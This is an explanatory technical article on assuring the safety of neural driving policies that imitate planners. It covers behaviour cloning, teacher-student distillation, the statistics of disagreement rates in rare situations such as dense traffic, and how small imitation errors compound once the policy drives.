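# Safety assurance of learned driving policies that imitate planners

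## What is a learned driving policy that imitates a planner?

A learned driving policy that imitates a planner is a neural network trained to choose a vehicle's path and speed as another program, the planner, would. The planner drives acceptably well, at least in simulation, but it cannot run in a real vehicle, perhaps because it is too slow or needs information that no real vehicle has. Engineers therefore run the planner on many driving situations, record its decisions, and train the network on the recordings until the two agree closely. The network then runs in the vehicle instead of the planner.

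Training a network to agree with the planner most of the time is not especially hard. But a network that matches the planner almost everywhere can still fail in situations that are scarce in its training data, often including dense city traffic. Putting such a network on the road requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of that argument depends on how closely the network matches the planner, and in which situations.

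### What a planner does

Automated vehicles have traditionally divided driving into four parts, together called the driving stack. Perception turns camera images and radar or laser returns into a description of the lanes, traffic lights, cars and people around the vehicle. Prediction estimates where the other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this division gives each part a clear job and lets engineers trace a failure to its source, but that the planner works only with the information the earlier parts pass on, which may be late or stripped of detail.

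The planner that Pulver, Eiras and colleagues (2020) used in *PILOT* is a good concrete case. It takes in an overhead view of the scene, a reference route and a predicted path for every other road user. It puts out a trajectory τ, which is a list of N+1 vehicle states at evenly spaced moments, reaching eight seconds ahead in one of their examples. To find the trajectory it solves an optimisation problem:

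minimise J(τ), subject to τ₀ = the vehicle's current state, g(τ) ≤ 0 and h(τ) = 0

The cost J rises when the ride is uncomfortable or progress is poor. The conditions in g keep the vehicle on the driveable surface, under the speed limit, within bounds on steering and acceleration, and clear of the predicted paths of other road users. The condition h requires each state to follow from the previous one under a simple model of how a car moves. In model predictive control (MPC), a planner solves a problem like this over a short horizon, applies the first action, and solves it again from the new state.

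This planner's constraints are written down, so an engineer can read what it will not do, as long as the predictions it receives are right. A network that imitates the planner has parameters that tend to produce similar trajectories, but no written list of constraints.

### Behaviour cloning

The usual way to make the copy is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with driving decisions as the labels. Engineers run the planner on n scenes and store each scene next to the planner's trajectory for it. The network receives the same scene and produces its own trajectory. A loss function then measures the gap between the two, and a training algorithm nudges the network's parameters θ in whatever direction shrinks the gap, over and over. Pulver and colleagues used a squared-error loss:

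L(θ) = (1/nN) Σᵢ ‖ρ̂ᵢ − ρᵢ‖² + μ‖θ‖²

Here ρᵢ holds the N positions that the planner chose in scene i, and ρ̂ᵢ holds the network's N positions for the same moments. The last term only discourages very large parameters.

Because the error is squared, a position one metre off adds a hundred times as much to the loss as a position ten centimetres off. The direction of the error makes no difference, so thirty centimetres towards a cyclist adds exactly as much as thirty centimetres towards an empty verge. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) uses absolute error instead of squared error because it tracks actual driving performance better.

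When several answers are right for the same input, a network minimizes squared error by predicting their average. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026), a report on an openly released driving model, gives the example of a fork where human drivers go either way and the averaged path runs between the lanes. A planner that always gives the same answer to the same input should cause less of this averaging. But the problem returns whenever the planner used information that the network doesn't receive, because two scenes can then look identical to the network and still have different labels.

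### Three reasons to copy a planner

The simplest reason to imitate a planner is speed. In one example scene, the planner of Pulver and colleagues took 175 milliseconds per planning step on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.4 metres. A network with the same inputs can produce a plan much faster. Pulver and colleagues passed the network's plan to a quick corrective optimiser and cut the total running time sevenfold. Because the network and planner receive the same information here, any disagreement between them is approximation error, which more data or a larger network could in principle remove.

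Other planners are fast enough but depend on information that a car will never have. A privileged planner gets the exact positions of all road users from a simulator, and the network has to reach the same decisions from sensor data. Chen, Zhou and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Learning by Cheating* (2019), using the open-source driving simulator CARLA. They trained a first network on about four hours of driving by a handcrafted autopilot, giving it a perfect overhead map of lanes, lights, vehicles and pedestrians. They then used that network as the teacher for a second one, which had only a forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left".

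Chen and colleagues explain that they use two rounds of imitation because learning to drive from images combines two hard problems, learning to see and learning to act, and two rounds let them tackle one at a time. Their camera network completed every task in the original CARLA benchmark, which no earlier system had done.

A student can learn from a teacher without a simulator. *DistillDrive* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the teacher annotations of recorded real scenes and the student the sensor data from the same scenes, and it halved the collision rate of its baseline. A student can perform nearly as well as its teacher. On a split of the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores planned trajectories on recorded scenes, the sensor-based student in *TerraTransfer++* (2026) scored 59.4 and its privileged teacher 62.1.

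But some of the gap between a privileged planner and the policy that imitates it may be impossible to close. If the planner brakes for a pedestrian standing behind a parked van, for example, the label is "brake", but nothing in the camera image explains it. Guan and colleagues conclude that a perfect driver with full information can be a poor teacher, and that a slightly more cautious one with realistic perception may produce decisions that are easier to learn.

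The newest reason to imitate a planner is that it is too large to run in the vehicle. Companies now train driving models that no on-board computer could run in real time, then train a small network on the large model's outputs, which is called distillation. The large model takes the planner's role. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the version used by Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Waymo adapts one foundation model into a "Teacher" that drives well but is too big for the vehicle, and distils it into a "Student" that makes the decisions on the road. The Student's architecture mirrors that of the large model to make the distillation as effective as possible.

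In Waymo's vehicles, a separate onboard layer checks every trajectory the Student proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer tests them against physical limits and traffic laws. When a check of this kind rejects an output, a fallback takes over, either a simpler system or a simple manoeuvre such as a controlled stop. Neither Waymo post gives a figure for how often the Student and Teacher disagree.

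The chipmaker NVIDIA sells carmakers much the same approach. Its Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and the company calls the Alpamayo family ["cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes"]. The version for the car has about 2 billion parameters, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), an account of a September 2026 industry summit.

The optimising planner of Pulver and colleagues has explicit constraints, so matching it closely has a definite meaning for safety. But a large driving model is itself a neural network. A perfect copy of it would be exactly as safe as the original, and how safe the original is would still have to be determined.

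### Why a planner is easier to copy than a person

Most driving policies trained by imitation learn from human drivers. KE:SAI's model, for instance, learned from about 1,800 hours of recorded human driving. Such recordings contain only one trajectory per scene, the one the driver took. Nobody can find out afterwards what the driver would have done if the car had been half a metre further left, or if a cyclist had been in the gap.

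Engineers can run a planner in any situation they can simulate and record its decision. Chen and colleagues used this in two ways. In every scene, they obtained the teacher's decision for all four possible commands (follow the lane, turn left, turn right, go straight), whereas a recording would have shown only the one the driver followed. They also let the half-trained camera network drive, collected the teacher's decisions in the situations that resulted, and trained the network on those as well. This second technique is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. *SimScale* (2025) applies the same principle to real scenes by simulating disturbed versions of them and using a planner to supply the correct trajectory. Labels from the planner generally worked better than labels that only steered the car back to where the human driver had ended up.

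Engineers can run the planner on scenes they generate, which helps with testing as well as training. The disagreement rate is the share of decisions on which policy and planner differ by more than a stated amount ε. Engineers can generate ten thousand crowded junctions that no car ever drove through and compute the rate there, whereas for human driving they can compute a similar rate only on recorded scenes. At 175 milliseconds per decision, a million decisions take a single computer about two days.

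Some planners come with a proof that the vehicle stays safe as long as its actual behaviour stays within some distance of the plan. The largest deviation from the planner's action for which this guarantee holds is the tolerated error, and it is a natural choice for ε.

All this depends on how realistic the simulation is. If the simulated pedestrians never hesitate, the disagreement rate applies only to traffic in which pedestrians never hesitate. A policy that works from cameras needs realistic images as well as realistic positions. A disagreement is not always a mistake, because two different trajectories can both be safe.

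### Testing the copy

An open-loop test compares the policy's outputs with the planner's on recorded situations, without letting the policy drive. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the vehicle. In NVIDIA's example of a lane change, the car in the next lane may stay on its recorded path even though its real driver would have reacted.

In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the vehicle, so each action changes the situations it meets next. Whether the other cars respond depends on the simulator. Some simulators replay recorded traffic, which cannot react to the vehicle, while others control each car with a behaviour model.

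Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different impressions of the same system. NVIDIA compared Alpamayo 2 Super with a smaller predecessor, using recorded human driving as the reference. In the open-loop test, the average position errors were nearly equal, at 0.911 metres for the new model and 0.916 for the old one. In closed-loop simulation, the new model scored 1.50 and the old one 1.37, a larger gap, though the margins of error overlap. The closed-loop runs also revealed collisions and near misses that open-loop measures cannot detect.

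One reason for such differences is distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in training and those the policy encounters in use. This can happen when a policy trained in one city drives in another. The policy can also cause the shift itself, when a small error moves the car to a position the planner would never have reached. The training data may contain little about what to do from there.

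Developers limit the outside kind by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is designed to operate. An ODD might be "city streets up to 50 km/h, by day, without snow". It limits what the policy has to handle, but doesn't specify how often each situation within those limits appears in the training data.

### Common on the road, rare in the data

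In this field, a rare case is a situation that makes up a small share of the training or test data, even if it is common on the road, as dense traffic can be.

Drivers often meet dense traffic. Congested hours averaged 2 hours 33 minutes across American metropolitan areas from April to June 2026, and 5 hours 45 minutes in Los Angeles, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Urban Congestion Report* (2026). Americans lost an average of 63 hours to traffic in 2024, the most ever measured, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Urban Mobility Report* (2025), and delays are no longer limited to rush hours.

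Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Den-TP* that scenes with more than 60 road users made up less than 2.5% of Argoverse 1, a widely used collection of real traffic recordings. This share can't be compared directly with the figure for slow motorways, because the two measure different things, but the mismatch is clear. Yang and colleagues also found that a model's error in predicting other road users' movements rose steadily with density, while its average error over the whole dataset stayed close to its error in quiet scenes.

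Some manoeuvres are scarcer still, including some that city drivers make every day. According to *FlowDrive* (Wang, Taş and colleagues, 2025), a million samples from nuPlan, a large set of recorded driving for training planners, might include about 350,000 of a simple stationary scene but only one of a lane change with another vehicle ahead.

A skew like this can change how a policy drives. Codevilla and colleagues describe a policy trained on data in which a stopped car nearly always stays stopped. The policy learned to associate low speed with no acceleration, and then had trouble pulling away after a stop. They also built NoCrash, a benchmark with a dense-traffic setting, and found in 2019 that no available method handled that setting reliably. Later that year, Chen and colleagues' camera network raised the best result in dense traffic by 18 percentage points.

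Developers can at least partly fix scarcity in the data. In *DeepUrban* (2026), adding drone recordings of crowded streets in Munich to an existing dataset's training data reduced the average error in predicting vehicles' paths by 44%. That result is for prediction, where the recording itself contains the right answer. For a policy that copies a planner, engineers can also simulate crowded streets and use the planner's output as the right answer, but only if they know that the data lack crowded streets.

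## What does a low average error say about rare cases?

Engineers can't detect such a gap in the data from the overall disagreement rate. Suppose they compare policy and planner on a million recorded decisions and find 1,000 disagreements, a rate of 0.1%. If 5,000 of the decisions (0.5%) came from dense traffic, all 1,000 disagreements could be among them. The policy would then disagree with the planner on one in five dense-traffic decisions.

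### How much an average can hide

The same arithmetic works for any situation. Let e be the overall disagreement rate, p the share of decisions that the situation makes up, d the disagreement rate within it, and r the rate everywhere else. Then

e = p·d + (1 − p)·r

Since r cannot be negative, p·d can be at most e, which gives

d ≤ e/p (or 1, if e/p is larger than 1)

With e = 0.1% and p = 0.5%, the limit is 20%. To guarantee a disagreement rate of at most 1% in dense traffic from the overall figure alone, e must be at most 0.01 × 0.005, or 0.005%. That allows 50 disagreements in a million decisions instead of 1,000.

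This assumes that somebody thought of dense traffic as a category. The dangerous combination may be one that nobody listed, such as rain at dusk with a cyclist on the left. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, calculate the worst average loss in any group of inputs that makes up at least a share α of the data, without naming the groups first. If μ is the expected loss in each kind of situation and E is the average over all the data, the answer is

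W(α) = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(μ − η, 0)]/α }

Setting η to zero gives the overall average divided by α. If a disagreement counts as 1 and an agreement as 0, this is again e/p. Other values of η can give a lower and more useful limit, but only if engineers have estimated how μ varies with rain, light or traffic, which requires more information than the overall average.

Li and colleagues also do the reverse calculation, fixing the worst acceptable loss and finding the smallest group for which the model still meets it. With only the simple bound, an e of 0.1% and a limit of 1% give a smallest group of 10% of decisions. Dense traffic, at 0.5% of decisions, is much too small a group for the bound to guarantee the 1% limit.

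Some difficult situations make up less than 0.1% of driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for situations such as flooded roads and cyclists losing control. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, which left 0.03% of the total. If those miles contain a similar share of the decisions, a policy that disagrees with its planner on 0.1% of all decisions could disagree on every decision in those miles.

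e/p is only an upper bound. If disagreements were spread evenly, the rate in dense traffic would be 0.1%, the same as everywhere else. But there is reason to expect them to cluster, because training for a low average tends to produce models that do well on easy examples at the expense of rarer, hard ones (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020, *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*).

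Learned driving policies can have failure rates that differ this much between situations. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports tests of two published policies on ordinary scenarios and on altered versions in which another vehicle's braking creates an avoidable danger. Flow Planner failed on 9% of the original scenarios and 58% of the altered ones, while Diffusion Planner failed on 2% and 15%. These percentages are a poor guide to how often either policy would fail on a real road, because the altered scenarios are designed to be hard.

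### How many clean samples it takes

Instead of relying on the bound, one can test the policy directly in dense traffic. If its true rate of disagreement with the planner there is d, and the samples are independent, the chance that it agrees with the planner in all n samples is (1 − d)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/d, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the policy agrees with the planner in all n samples, we can say with 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate is below about 3/n.

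This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided n is above 30. The rule also works within subgroups, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, gives age and gender groups as examples.

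Supporting a rate below 1% in dense traffic therefore takes about 300 independent dense-traffic scenes. If only one in 200 samples from ordinary driving is dense, collecting those scenes takes about 60,000 samples. Using the overall rate to support the same limit also takes 60,000 samples (3/0.00005), but the policy then has to match the planner in all of them, including on empty roads where a disagreement might not matter. At the 0.03% share in Waymo's logs, collecting 300 scenes would take a million samples, which is why testers try to find or generate rare scenes instead of waiting for them.

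A single disagreement among the 300 scenes raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Testing more situations also makes it more likely that at least one will show no disagreements by chance. If twenty situations each have a true disagreement rate of 1%, and engineers test 300 scenes of each, about one of the twenty will show none. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1% in all twenty, engineers need roughly 600 scenes of each with no disagreements.

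### Why consecutive frames do not count

A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 300 during half a minute in a traffic jam, perhaps all behind the same lorry. If it handles the first one correctly, it will probably handle the other 299 correctly too, so they add little information.

The validation part of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving, has 6,019 labelled frames. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that these frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, so its statistical analysis resamples whole scenes, not frames. By the rule of three, finding no disagreements in 6,019 independent frames would support a disagreement rate below 0.05%, whereas finding none in 150 independent scenes supports only a rate below 2%.

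The effective number of samples is somewhere in between. A common approximation is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per scene, and ρ is the correlation between frames in the same scene. With 40 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5, the 6,019 frames are equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994) warned in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis* that successive runs of a program are often not independent, and that assuming they are can seriously distort the estimate of its reliability. Correlation can also make errors more harmful, because a car can usually recover from one odd decision lasting a tenth of a second, but perhaps not from twenty in a row.

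Separate scenes can also be related if they come from the same junction on the same afternoon or from one simulator template. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, a Waymo study of policies trained on expert driving, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) took the sensible precaution of never putting recordings from the same vehicle on the same day into both the training and the test data.

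### Left, right and the average of the two

A count of disagreements is only as meaningful as the measure engineers use to compare two plans. That measure can fail, for example, when there is a box in the middle of an otherwise empty road.

Suppose that in a set of nearly identical scenes, the planner steers 1.5 metres to the left of the box half the time and 1.5 metres to the right the other half, because it rates the two paths almost equally and a tiny detail decides between them. A network that always goes left matches the planner exactly in half the scenes and is 3 metres off in the rest, so its mean squared error is 4.5. A network that drives straight into the box is always 1.5 metres off, so its mean squared error is 2.25, half that of the network that always passes safely. Mean absolute error doesn't distinguish the two networks, since it is 1.5 metres for both.

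*Learning to Shift Attention for Motion Generation* (2021) reports an experiment of this kind. People drew 30 demonstration curves around an obstacle, some passing it on one side and some on the other. Most of the methods tested averaged the two kinds of curve and ran into the obstacle, and one had a success rate of zero.

Gradually changing the left-hand path into the right-hand one would make it cross the obstacle at some point. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, therefore train their network to copy only the planner's choice of side for each obstacle, and leave the path to an optimiser. Bronstein and colleagues' network instead outputs a mixture of eight probability distributions, so that different good answers can stay separate.

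### Four measures of closeness

Engineers can compare the two trajectories, the manoeuvres, or the planning objective values, or they can measure only the largest error. Each of these measures can be large when the difference is harmless and small when it is dangerous.

| Measure | Large but harmless | Small but dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory distance: the average gap between the two planned positions at the same moments | The policy leaves an empty junction two seconds later and stays 20 metres behind | The policy passes a cyclist with 30 centimetres less room |
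| Manoeuvre agreement: the share of decisions with the same label, such as "brake" or "pass on the left" | The policy passes a box on the left and the planner on the right, with plenty of room on both sides | Both brake, but the policy starts half a second later |
| Extra planner cost: the cost J of the policy's trajectory minus that of the planner's | The policy waits behind a parked van although the other lane is clear | The policy cuts across a pedestrian's path as smoothly and quickly as the planner goes round it |
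| Worst-case error: the largest deviation in any tested decision | The policy once stops for a plastic bag with nobody behind it | No deviation exceeds 25 centimetres, but one of them happens in a gap with 20 to spare |

Trajectory distance is the easiest measure to compute, and it is somewhat useful. Among 19 entries to Waymo's WOD-E2E challenge, Xu and colleagues found a mild link between a low average distance from the recorded path and a high score based on expert ratings. But one entry with one of the lowest average distances scored well below most of the others. Experts rated three possible trajectories per scene, and a policy's plan received the rating of whichever one it stayed close to. A plan could deviate four times as far along the road as across it. A plan that fell between a trajectory that kept to the lane and one that changed lanes got the minimum score.

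*Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar comparison from closed-loop tests. One policy stayed closer to the expert's path than another, with an average distance of 0.46 against 0.74, but left the road more often, with normalised counts of 141 against 82. The closer policy had far fewer rear collisions, however, so which policy was better depends on the kind of failure.

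Extra planner cost doesn't penalise a network for passing the box in the road on the opposite side from the planner, because two equally good sides cost the same. *Deep-PANTHER* (2022), which imitates an optimising planner that often has several valid answers, reports total cost alongside squared error for its network. But planners can also have constraints that the cost doesn't include. In the planner of Pulver and colleagues, the rule against hitting other road users is a constraint and not part of the cost J. A trajectory that breaks this rule can therefore cost less than the planner's own, so engineers have to check the constraints separately.

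A driving policy is not penalised for behaviour that its cost function or score leaves out. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, showed this for the main score of the NAVSIM benchmark, which gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on everything the score covers, except that one of each pair ran an average of 8.80 metres against the traffic direction. The mean score changed by 0.000019.

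Manoeuvre agreement is a suitable measure for decisions such as whether to pass left or right, and Lee and colleagues show how a network can get these decisions wrong without the errors standing out in an average. Their planner solves a separate problem for each combination of sides on which to pass the obstacles, 16 for four obstacles, and picks the solution with the lowest objective value. It succeeded in 97 of 100 simulated runs through mixed traffic. Their main network succeeded in 90, and three simpler networks in between 80 and 83. Lee and colleagues consider the differences between the networks too small to show which design is better.

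The next test isolated one situation by moving one obstacle away from another to widen the gap between them. The planner and the main network both changed sides when the gap reached between 3.22 and 3.54 metres. The simpler networks never changed sides. In a scene where such a gap was closing, they drove through it with 14 centimetres of clearance, while the planner went around with 57 centimetres. The simpler networks also arrived about three seconds earlier, so a test of travel time would have ranked them first.

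Gaps almost wide enough to pass through were rare in the training data, and all the networks trained on the same extra examples of them. Only the main network, which had the distances between pairs of obstacles as an explicit input, learned to switch.

Worst-case error looks like the strictest of the four measures, and it is the most useful one when the planner comes with a tolerated error to compare it against. Without that tolerance, it is unclear whether a worst-case error of 25 centimetres is acceptable. The policy may also make larger errors that the test did not find.

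### What the average supports

An overall disagreement rate is a fair way to compare two versions of a policy on the same scenes, and it limits the total number of disagreements in driving that resembles the test data. The e/p bound also limits the disagreement rate in common situations. If the overall rate is 0.1%, the rate is at most 1% in any situation that makes up at least a tenth of decisions.

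These claims depend on the mix of situations staying the same. Distribution shift can change that mix, whether it comes from a new city or from the policy's own errors. If the policy with 20% disagreement in dense traffic moves to a city centre where dense traffic makes up 10% of decisions, its overall disagreement rate rises from 0.1% to at least 2%, even though the policy has not changed.

With separate error rates for each situation, engineers can recalculate the total for a new city and see weaknesses that the total hides. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) found that driving systems with similar overall scores in the CARLA simulator failed in quite different ways. Splitting the results by scenario also revealed a persistent difficulty with scenes containing many obstacles. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), which edits hazards into existing scenes, gives a policy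 called DrivoR a hazard-compliance score of 4.86% overall but only 2.61% in scenes that involve bypassing something or competing for a gap.

An assessment should report the planner's results alongside the policy's, because hard situations are hard for the planner too. Bronstein and colleagues trained a classifier to score ten-second segments of driving by how likely they were to produce a collision or close call, then reported success at several levels of difficulty. Every policy did worse on the harder segments, as did the expert, and plain behaviour cloning declined the most.

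Severity needs separate reporting for much the same reason. In the full test set of Bronstein and colleagues, the best policy collided with something in 0.77% of segments, about fifteen times the expert's rate of 0.05%. Some of those collisions may have happened only because the other vehicles in the simulator followed their recorded paths and could not react. The overall success rates were much closer, at 98.22% for the policy and 98.62% for the expert. The policy strayed from its route less often than the expert, in 0.69% of segments against 1.07%, which offset about half of the increase in collisions.

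## How do small errors grow once the policy is driving?

Once the policy drives, one error can make the next more likely.

Suppose the policy steers slightly too little in a bend and ends up 20 centimetres closer to the kerb than the planner would have been. The planner never drove that line, so the training data contain few examples of what to do there. The network extrapolates, its next steering angle is a little worse, and soon the car is 40 centimetres off, where the data are even thinner. This growth is called compounding error. An open-loop test would show only the first mistake, because in the next frame of the recording the car is back where the planner put it.

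### The T² bound

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Say a drive consists of T decisions, each costing between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and the policy disagrees with the planner on a share e of the decisions along the planner's own drives. The chance of at least one disagreement during a drive is then at most T·e. In the worst case the policy never recovers from the first one and every later decision costs 1, so a drive with a disagreement costs at most T more than the planner's. Together these give

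extra cost ≤ T × (T·e) = T²e

With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the chance of a disagreement is at most 0.1 and the extra cost is at most 10, out of a possible 100. If errors had no after-effects, the extra cost would be at most T·e, or 0.1. After-effects can therefore raise the maximum extra cost by a factor of 100 for the same disagreement rate.

Counting only the decisions that remain after the first error roughly halves the figure, to about 5, but it still grows with T². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that Ross and Bagnell found a three-state problem in which this quadratic growth occurs.

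If the policy's disagreement rate e is 0.1% on the planner's drives, T²e exceeds T, the highest possible cost, once a drive passes 1,000 decisions. At ten decisions a second, the bound is therefore useless after 100 seconds, and the low disagreement rate can't, by itself, rule out disaster on a two-minute drive.

### What DAgger changes

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, attacks the cause by adding the planner's decisions in situations that the half-trained policy reaches. The training data then include cars that are 20 centimetres too close to the kerb, together with the planner's way of getting back. The bound becomes

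extra cost ≤ μ·T·e′

Here e′ is the disagreement rate in the situations the policy itself visits, and μ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the planner drives from then on. With T = 100 and e′ = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.1μ.

The strength of DAgger's guarantee depends on μ. If the policy drifts in an empty lane, the planner can easily steer back. If μ is about 1, the limit is 0.1 instead of 10. But if the policy pulls out in front of a lorry, even a perfect planner may be unable to recover. Then μ can be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again. Since μ is a maximum over all situations, one unrecoverable mistake is enough to make it large. Dense traffic leaves less room and time to correct a mistake, so the guarantee is probably weakest there.

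Engineers can compute the rate e from recordings, but to measure the rate e′ they have to let the policy drive and run the planner alongside it.

### When the length of the drive stops mattering

For more than a decade, the T² bound was the standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that this quadratic growth in error is avoidable under certain assumptions.

Their argument is about whole drives rather than single decisions. Let ρ be the chance that the policy ever disagrees with the planner during a drive. Until the first disagreement, the policy and the planner take the car through the same situations, so ρ is the same whichever is driving. The extra cost is at most R·ρ, where R is the largest total cost a drive can have. This agrees with the older result. If we know only that e is 0.001, ρ could be as high as 0.1, and with R = 100 the limit is again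 10.

The advance is that, with n recorded drives, the limit on ρ falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the drives are. If each decision can add up to 1 to the cost, the limit on the extra cost then grows with T instead of T². If the total cost has a fixed ceiling, as when only a crash counts and a crash ends the drive, that limit does not depend on the length of the drive.

This requires a planner that always gives the same action in the same situation, and a network that can reproduce the planner exactly. The network must use one set of parameters for the whole drive, as driving policies normally do. It must also be trained with the logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability the network gives to the planner's action, rather than a loss based on the distance between two trajectories. Under these conditions, no method that queries the planner during training, including DAgger,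 can do better in general.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the imitators did no worse on longer tasks. But in a bracket-matching task, performance fell as sequences got longer, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

The assumption most likely to fail in a vehicle is that the network can reproduce the planner. No camera network can match a planner that brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. If the best available network disagrees with the planner on 0.1% of decisions, more recordings won't remove that disagreement. In general, the T² growth applies to it, unless the mismatch is also small by the stricter measure of whole drives.

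### Steering angles never match exactly

The argument about whole drives also relies on exact agreement. That standard suits discrete choices such as board game moves, but not continuous ones such as steering angles, where the policy might choose 2.31 degrees and the planner 2.30. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner with enough samples can approximate a smooth function arbitrarily closely and still be expected not to match it exactly at any point. With a tolerance of zero, its disagreement rate is 100%. A tolerance above zero makes the rate meaningful, but the small differences it permits can grow exponentially.

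One of their simplified examples shows how small errors can grow. Let x be the car's deviation from the planner's path and u the policy's correction. Suppose the next deviation is either 1.05x + u or −1.05x + u, and the policy must be chosen without knowing which. The correction u = −1.05x removes the deviation in the first case but more than doubles it in the second. With no correction, the size of the deviation grows by 5% per step in both cases. Any correction proportional to x leaves growth of at least 5% per step in one of them. Recordings of a planner that always stays at x = 0 can't be used to determine which case applies, because they contain no corrections.

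The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues is more surprising because it concerns systems in which disturbances die out by themselves. For such systems, they construct problems where any smooth, deterministic policy trained only on recordings has an error in use about 1.05^T times its error on the recordings, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of decisions. For T = 100, that factor is about 130. In systems where disturbances grow unless corrected, the factor can be 2^T, whatever the training method. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 would then reach the maximum cost after about ten decisions.

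These are worst cases built for a proof, and they don't predict what a given car will do. In Foster and colleagues' walking robot experiment, which also used continuous actions, the imitating policy showed no such growth in errors. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe several ways to avoid it. If engineers know how the system responds, they can restrict training to policies that keep it stable. Engineers know fairly well how a car responds to steering, but much less about how other drivers respond to the car.

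Better data can also prevent the exponential growth. If the recordings cover a broad enough range of states and the expert reliably corrects deviations, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only polynomially with T. This is a good reason to start the planner from disturbed positions, as *SimScale* does, instead of recording only its normal driving.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on their difficult system. As training went on, the plain behaviour-cloning policy's error on held-out recordings fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random control inputs did better than every learned policy because the system is stable on its own and random inputs don't systematically push it away. Policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided exponential error growth.

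### Open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar result for driving in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They tested planners on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, which includes a simulator as well as recordings. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's eight-second plan matches what the human driver did. The closed-loop scores cover collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules. One closed-loop test uses traffic that replays its recorded paths, and the other uses simulated cars that react to the vehicle ahead. All scores run from 0 to 100.

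| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 82 | 57 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 76 | 45 | 44 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 44 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score. It is a small network that receives the centre line of its route and its own recent motion, but no information about other road users. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula from 2000, has the worst open-loop score but beat every learned planner in closed loop.

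Part of this mismatch comes from using a human driver as the reference, not from compounding errors. In one scenario, IDM loses open-loop points just for taking a different lane from the human, even though it then drives safely. In the same scenario, PDM-Open chooses the human's lane, but after half a second of driving it starts to extrapolate its own errors, and it eventually leaves the road.

Another experiment separates the two effects better. Dauner and colleagues added learned corrections to the plans of PDM-Closed. When the corrections applied only to the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, the open-loop score was 84 and the reactive closed-loop score was 92. When they applied to the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so an average over eight seconds mostly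 measures parts of the plan that are never driven.

These scores are old, and learned planners have improved a great deal since. The mismatch also occurs when the expert is a planner instead of a person. *Validity Learning on Failures* (Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on the decisions of a rule-based planner in CARLA and found that low open-loop error did not reliably mean good closed-loop driving.

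### Copying the last action

A policy can also score well on recordings by learning the wrong rule, such as repeating the previous action. Suppose the planner changes its action once in every 1,000 decisions, for example to start braking. In a recording, the previous action is always the planner's, so the policy is wrong only at the moment of each change. Its disagreement rate is 0.001, the same as in the T² example. When the policy drives, it repeats its own previous action instead, so it never starts braking.

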